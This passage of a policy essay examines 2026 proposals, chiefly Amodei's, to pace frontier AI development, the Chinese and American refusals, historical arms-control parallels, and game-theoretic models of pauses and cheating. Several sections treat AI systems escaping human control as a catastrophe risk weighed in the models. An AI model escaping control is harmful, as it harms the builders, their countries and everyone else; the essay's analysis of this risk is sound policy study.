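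The engineers were giving their own opinions, but Chinese companies were acting on similar views. Z.ai, a Beijing laboratory, announced on 13 September that it had raised 33.5 billion yuan (about $5 billion) and planned to spend 60 per cent of it on its next models and on a system that could train itself entirely. A few days earlier, Zhou Bowen, head of the Shanghai AI Lab, and engineers at ByteDance had submitted a paper with a five-stage plan for systems that improve their own code.

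### China's own warning

On 14 September, the same day as the foreign ministry's rebuke, a Chinese standards body published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework, written under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework states that AI is showing a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, and that the possibility of the technology outrunning human anticipation and control "demands attention and vigilance".

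Amodei had pointed to the same danger two days earlier. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia University, told *The Guardian* that there was "more common ground than people might assume" between his views and the Chinese government's. The new edition also covers autonomous agents and the cybersecurity risks of frontier models.

However, calling for vigilance falls far short of proposing a limit. China's latest Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI one of the country's main development strategies, and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said that Beijing regarded AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American firms.

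Hanania, in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, asks why a state so ready to censor games and films had not already tried to slow AI research. The best available answer is probably Su's, that China had spent years closing the gap and a halt would have lost it those gains. The Chinese government does regulate AI in other ways. It has kept a register of algorithms since 2022, and in 2026 it shifted from controlling what AI systems produce to controlling what they do.

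None of the Chinese statements in September contained a proposal to cap training or slow development. There is less evidence about states without a frontier laboratory, because public attention stayed on Washington and Beijing. Kumari worries that these states could have little influence over the rules if the United States and China treat AI mainly as a race.

### The measured gap

Both sides agreed that China had been catching up, but they measured the distance in different ways.

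| Who and when | The American lead |
|---|---|
| Stanford University's AI Index, 2026 | 2.7 per cent in overall performance |
| Amodei, July 2026 | Distillation can cut it to a few months |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| Anthropic's aim for 2028, May 2026 | 12 to 24 months |

According to Qi, who cites the Stanford figure, leading American and Chinese models had traded places at the top of various rankings since early 2025. That percentage is hard to compare with Amodei's estimate in months. Two models can have nearly the same average score even if only one can carry out a long cyberattack, and the percentage gap shrinks when the tests become too easy for both. JPMorgan concluded that models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which Chinese companies released for free that summer, were close to the American frontier, but that the United States was still ahead in capability.

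Bauschard objects to any single figure for the gap, because one country can lead in cyber offence while another leads in robotics or in the number of factories that use AI. He argues that a gap matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. This is a fair criticism of Amodei, who wrote of a Chinese lead without saying how large a lead would be dangerous.

Some writers thought the American lead was safer than Amodei feared. Alberto described China as too far behind for a slowdown to endanger Western dominance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that Chinese companies would push the frontier much further if the Americans stopped. If those companies depend on distillation, a slower American frontier would give them less to copy, so the lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay, though only an actual slowdown could test this. Amodei's own account of distillation supports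 this argument, but he did not relax his limit because of it.

### The summit and the dialogue

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 September. The *China Daily* editorial had called for cooperation "where neither can manage the consequences alone" and named the planned AI safety talks as an opportunity. *The Washington Post* called a strict agreement unlikely, since Beijing was sceptical and Trump had just rejected a slowdown. The guest list was a small hint of American priorities. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) noted reports that Altman would attend the state dinner, while Amodei was telling CBS News that he held "a hawkish position on China".

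Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks. The Americans called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the Chinese statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. As announced, the arrangements let each government warn the other about an accident but didn't oblige either to slow down.

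On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covered internal controls and outside auditors, and Amodei later said that it called for steps similar to the evaluators he had proposed. Washington had accepted part of his first step, but not the slowdown it was meant to verify.

### From October to December

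The companies kept releasing models. Google released four in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's campaign, reports that Google said the last of them, Neon, ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents. OpenAI released new versions of its Astra and Sol models in November. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more models on 9 November.

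OpenAI suggested a way of measuring the pace of progress. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, it published figures on how the perplexity of its models had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. A speed limit needs some such measure. The New Indian Express article had pointed out that satellites could count the missiles limited in 1972, whereas a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Perplexity alone does not solve this problem, because each company reports its own figures and chooses the test texts. Evaluators embedded in the companies could check both.

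Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and thresholds that companies must meet before they advance further. He also announced two measures that Anthropic had taken alone. It had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable, though safety work was exempt.

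He wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. Older models could still do research in the meantime, so the wait would slow the cycle without stopping it. The delay could matter a good deal when releases come quickly. Anthropic released two of its autumn models 48 days apart. If it had also finished training them about 48 days apart, and both had advanced the frontier, a 60-day wait would have kept the first from helping to improve future models until after the second was ready.

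Amodei estimated the lead over China at six to twelve months, so the six-week delay was a significant sacrifice, equal to between 12 and 23 per cent of that lead. He called the delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

Tech Trenches disputed how much this restraint proved. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and the company alone would decide when its safety work was good enough to start. Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay, telling investors on 26 October that it had put off a training run for more than a month to protect its models from theft. The blog conceded that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. The disclosure also supports Amodei on the question of motive, because a company that only wanted publicity would have had little reason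 to bury the delay among its risk factors.

Amodei still described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi asked whether he would want a pause that included every relevant country. Without an answer, readers cannot tell whether China is his main objection or only the easiest one to defend. Amodei also backed three bills that would tighten chip controls, so his position on China had not softened since September.

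Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the regulator, and that rules for rich laboratories would let them shut out newcomers. His complaint is the same as Zhang's but comes from inside the industry. However, Amodei meant his speed limit for frontier companies, so it would not affect most start-ups.

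Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders thought the plan was too weak. They had proposed a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Both caucus with the Democrats, who had won both houses of Congress in the November elections and were due to take control in January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

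## What the historical record predicts about who will propose an AI pause

If the historical pattern holds, the government most likely to propose an AI pause is one that is ahead and expects its lead to shrink. In September 2026, however, company heads in the leading country called for a pause, and both their government and China's refused. The pattern was weak, but it fits part of what happened, including China's refusal.

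### Five kinds of actor

The table applies the record of 1898 to 1986 to five positions in the AI race.

| Actor | What the record predicts | What happened, 2023–2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government ahead and pulling away | Refuses, or offers terms it expects rivals to reject | Washington refused | Hit, if the lead was growing |
| Government ahead with a shrinking lead | Proposes a limit on what its rival is catching up in | Washington refused | Miss, if the lead was shrinking |
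| Government behind and closing | Refuses, or offers a ban that would stop the leader first | Beijing refused | Hit |
| Government behind and losing ground | Proposes a halt, partly to save money | No known proposal | Miss or unclear |
| State or company outside the race | Supports the widest limits | Campaigners asked for a pause, then a ban | Hit |

Washington fills two rows because it is hard to say whether its lead was growing. Trump said that the United States was ahead and had to stay there, and the rule predicts that a government that believes this will refuse a pause. Anthropic complained in July that Chinese companies were closing the gap, and if they were, the refusal counts against the rule. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates the American lead at about seven months and assumes that current trends will continue. Governments act on their own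 forecasts, so it is probably fairer to count the refusal in the rule's favor. But this is a weak test, because the refusal can be counted either way depending on whose view of the lead is used.

China fits the prediction most clearly. It was behind and catching up, and its officials and newspapers objected that the plan would preserve American dominance. In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also kept Chinese companies from the best chips.

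The record also suggests what a Chinese offer might contain. In 1946 Gromyko proposed banning a bomb that only the Americans had. President Xi has called for a global framework for governing AI and presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI, where its companies are strong. His position fits the rule that governments propose terms sparing their own strengths, but it is not a freeze, and Beijing made no offer like Gromyko's.

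No government that was behind and losing ground, as Russia was in 1898, proposed an AI pause. Governments other than the two leaders did take up AI risk. Britain hosted a summit in November 2023 at which 28 countries signed a declaration of concern about catastrophic risks, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the EU had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). These governments did not ask for a halt, perhaps because a halt saves money only for a state that is paying to keep up. Trailing companies were divided. Musk backed a pause in 2023 and a slower pace in 2026, while Zuckerberg, whose company also trailed Anthropic and OpenAI, saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown.

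It is easy to predict that outsiders will support a limit, because they give up little. In 1899 Persia and Bulgaria voted for limits on rifles that the leading armies rejected. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, and neither runs a frontier laboratory. Outsiders who hope to enter the race behave differently, as China and France did when they refused to sign the test ban in 1963.

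The September exchange looks more like 1907, when the leading naval power offered restraint and a rising rival declined, than 1899, when the proposer was behind. Anthropic made a similar offer from a similar position, and China also declined. But Anthropic is a company, whereas the British prime minister made the 1907 offer himself. A closer parallel would be British shipyards asking for fewer battleships while the cabinet ordered more. Unlike many past proposers, Anthropic was also not obviously short of money. Karpf notes that it had just had two consecutive profitable quarters.

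### Motives behind the 2026 proposals

In the historical cases, rivals learned more from a proposer's willingness to accept inspection and give something up early than from the timing of its proposal or terms that looked equal.

The case for Amodei's sincerity can start in 2023, when Anthropic did not back a six-month pause on models stronger than GPT-4. Anthropic had nothing publicly available that strong, so the pause would have helped it catch up, and a company using safety to improve its position would have had good reason to support it. In 2026 Anthropic opened itself to outside evaluators before it knew whether its rivals would do the same, and those evaluators have since started work. Inspection is a considerable sacrifice for a company whose secrets are among its main assets. Anthropic also put off its next large training run without waiting for anyone else. Amodei had been involved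 in research on AI's risks since 2016, well before he co-founded the company, and he says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

He was not alone in the industry. In July, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American policy institute. Many of them presumably own shares that would gain from faster growth.

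The case that Anthropic acted from self-interest is also strong. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company's June call for a slowdown came days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Equal limits on American laboratories would also have tended to keep Anthropic near the top. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Companies trailing Anthropic might conclude from this that they would stay behind.

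He also believes that his strategy of drawing other companies towards safer practices works better for the company in front, so he has a principled as well as a commercial reason to want the lead. The rules he proposes would burden a small challenger more, because it has less revenue to pay for audits. The New Indian Express connects this suspicion with the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them.

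A proposal to slow down can be sincere and also serve the proposer's interests. Campbell-Bannerman wanted to spend less on warships, and his terms would have kept Germany second. Amodei is probably sincere about the danger, since he accepted inspection first, but he prefers remedies that leave his company's position intact. His sacrifices so far are small compared with the fifteen new ships that Hughes offered to scrap. The Soviet Union kept its anti-satellite moratorium after the United States had overtaken it. Anthropic's two-week wait before using new models for research would be stronger evidence of sincerity if the company also kept to it after a rival overtook it.

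### Where the comparison with weapons weakens

A battleship mainly threatens the enemy, so a navy that gives one up loses some of its safety. An AI system that escapes control could harm the company and country that built it as well as their rivals. The nearest historical parallel is fallout, which helped make the 1963 test ban popular both in countries that were ahead and in those that were behind. The historical rules leave out a state's fear of its own weapon, so they may underestimate how often those with a secure lead would want to stop.

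Companies also have different interests from states. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), drawing on Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison, note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that governments built nuclear weapons, whereas private companies drive AI and may undervalue national interests. This helps explain why Amodei and Trump asked for different things in response to the same Chinese competition. Fujimoto and Benz add that AI may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. The talks that led to the 1963 test ban treaty lasted nearly five years. If talks of the same length had begun when OpenAI released GPT-4, they would end in late 2027.

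A leader in AI also speeds up its rival. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans so closely. They distill American models and learn which techniques work without having to find out for themselves. ChinaTalk therefore expects that limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, and that delays in releasing finished models might even widen it. By contrast, German shipyards did not slow down when Britain laid down fewer ships. If the estimate is right, a leading country gives up less by slowing than the naval cases suggest, which weakens Trump's objection.

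Progress in software is also hard to measure. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could use instruments to tell banned missiles from permitted ones. Fujimoto and Benz know of no equivalent for AI, because researchers cannot yet read a model's inner workings well enough to convince every expert. Amodei took the missile talks of the 1970s as his model for a speed limit on AI self-improvement, but The New Indian Express objects that nobody has built an instrument to measure that speed.

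Inspectors could count chips and data centres instead. Finke assumes a cap on the computing power used for training, and warns that it would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. The 1972 freeze on launchers similarly did not limit warheads, and governments signed it anyway.

### When fear outweighs the prize

Roussel and colleagues ask when a moratorium would serve a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of what it built. Pausing means taking full precautions, and one of the two states still wins, so the model's moratorium is closer to Amodei's pacing than to a ban.

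Four things decide the outcome:

- the capability gap, which sets each state's chance of winning;
- the winner's advantage (W), from 0 if the loser does just as well to 1 if the winner takes everything;
- uncertainty about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence, which makes a small lead count for less;
- the cost of losing control (C), as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

The key variable is C, how bad losing control would be relative to how good winning would be. Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the paper's scale). If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe win, so pausing is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 per cent, but 15 per cent of its wins end in catastrophe. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 if C is above about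 1.6. A government that puts C above that level should pause, provided its rival pauses too.

In general, a state prefers to pause alongside its rival when

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)q - 1$$

where s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), σ is the uncertainty, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. The next table uses the paper's equations to compare a level race with one in which the leader would have a 90 per cent chance of winning if both paused.

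| Cost of losing control | Level race | Leader far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 1 to 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 1.6 to 3.7 | Both pause if each trusts the other | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 3.7 to 8.9 | Both pause if each trusts the other | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

A wide lead makes a joint pause harder to reach. In the model, a follower with a 10 per cent chance of winning can raise it to 33 per cent by racing while the leader pauses, so it must fear catastrophe much more before it will stop. Chip controls that cut its chance of winning to 1 per cent would raise that threshold from 3.7 to 4.1, which supports the complaint in The New Indian Express that Amodei's controls do nothing to bring China into an agreement. But the controls would also make it less dangerous if China raced, because the modelled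 chance that a racing follower wins and loses control of its AI drops from 5 per cent to under 1 per cent.

Under the model, people who agree about the gap can still disagree about a pause because they assign different values to C and W. Trump called fears about AI a hoax, which amounts to a low C, and said that "whoever wins AI wins," which sets W at its maximum. If W were 0.7, the threshold in a level race would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. But nobody can measure C in advance, so a believer in the model can explain any refusal afterwards by saying that the government was not afraid enough.

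Roussel and colleagues think that governments' fear is rising, and cite expert statements, polls and the new safety institutes. They wrote in May 2026, and Washington's reply in September suggested the opposite. The states in their model share one view of the danger, choose only once and face no third competitor, and Roussel and colleagues admit that changing these assumptions could change the results. Their paper had not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

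### A pause that gets harder to police

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Gan models a pause agreed between a leader and a follower six months behind, in which the follower secretly restarts. In the model, the follower takes 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, twice its original lag. At first, 81 per cent of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As the gap closes, it has less left to copy and must rely on its own slower research.

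Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheats later therefore starts from the same place with more power. It needs 8.61 months if it restarts a year into the pause, and 5.74 months if it restarts after two years. Inspectors who took ten months to discover the cheating would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year in.

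To work out how much inspection the two countries would pay for, Gan gives each a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and its rival does not respond, and 1.0 if both race. Cheating loses its advantage over complying when the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 per cent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the time available to discover cheating shrinks, inspectors need to check more often to keep that chance at 32 per cent. After 18.9 months the checks cost more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

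Gan presents these dates as illustrations. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the payoffs. Gan also assumes that a country gains a decisive advantage by passing the level at which its rival paused, but in the same simulation a leader that waits out the whole 36-month pause still reaches the most advanced level first. When Gan uses the simulation's own risk figures, which are much higher, a race is so dangerous that the victim of cheating would rather not restart. Its threat to restart therefore deters nobody until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

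The window shrinks only because the number of chips grows. A treaty that also froze chip numbers would keep the window from shrinking, but it would limit the computing power available to ordinary customers, and governments would probably find it much harder to accept.

A follower that is nearly equal to the leader can catch up sooner by cheating on a freeze. One with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to repeat 1972, when the superpowers froze their launchers after the Soviet Union had caught up. Launchers took years to build, and each side already had well over a thousand, so a cheat could not have overtaken its rival in a few months. For AI, the rough equality that makes a freeze acceptable to the follower may also make it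 harder to enforce.

Gan's simulation also suggests that restraint by one side can increase the overall risk. One rule requires researchers to use models that are some months old, similar to Anthropic's wait before it uses new models for research. The rule cuts the risk from the leader's own programme from 75 to 68 per cent. But if the follower keeps racing, the risk to the world rises from 80 to 87 per cent, because the leader slows down late, when models are most dangerous, and the follower catches up. Anthropic waits only two weeks, so any such effect would be smaller.

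Short agreements suit a shrinking window, and governments have tended to accept them more readily than permanent ones. Finke recommends a fixed term, after which a new international body would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. Signatories could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The notice period is that short because the fastest builders have needed only about four months to build a frontier data centre, and a country outside the agreement might do the same.
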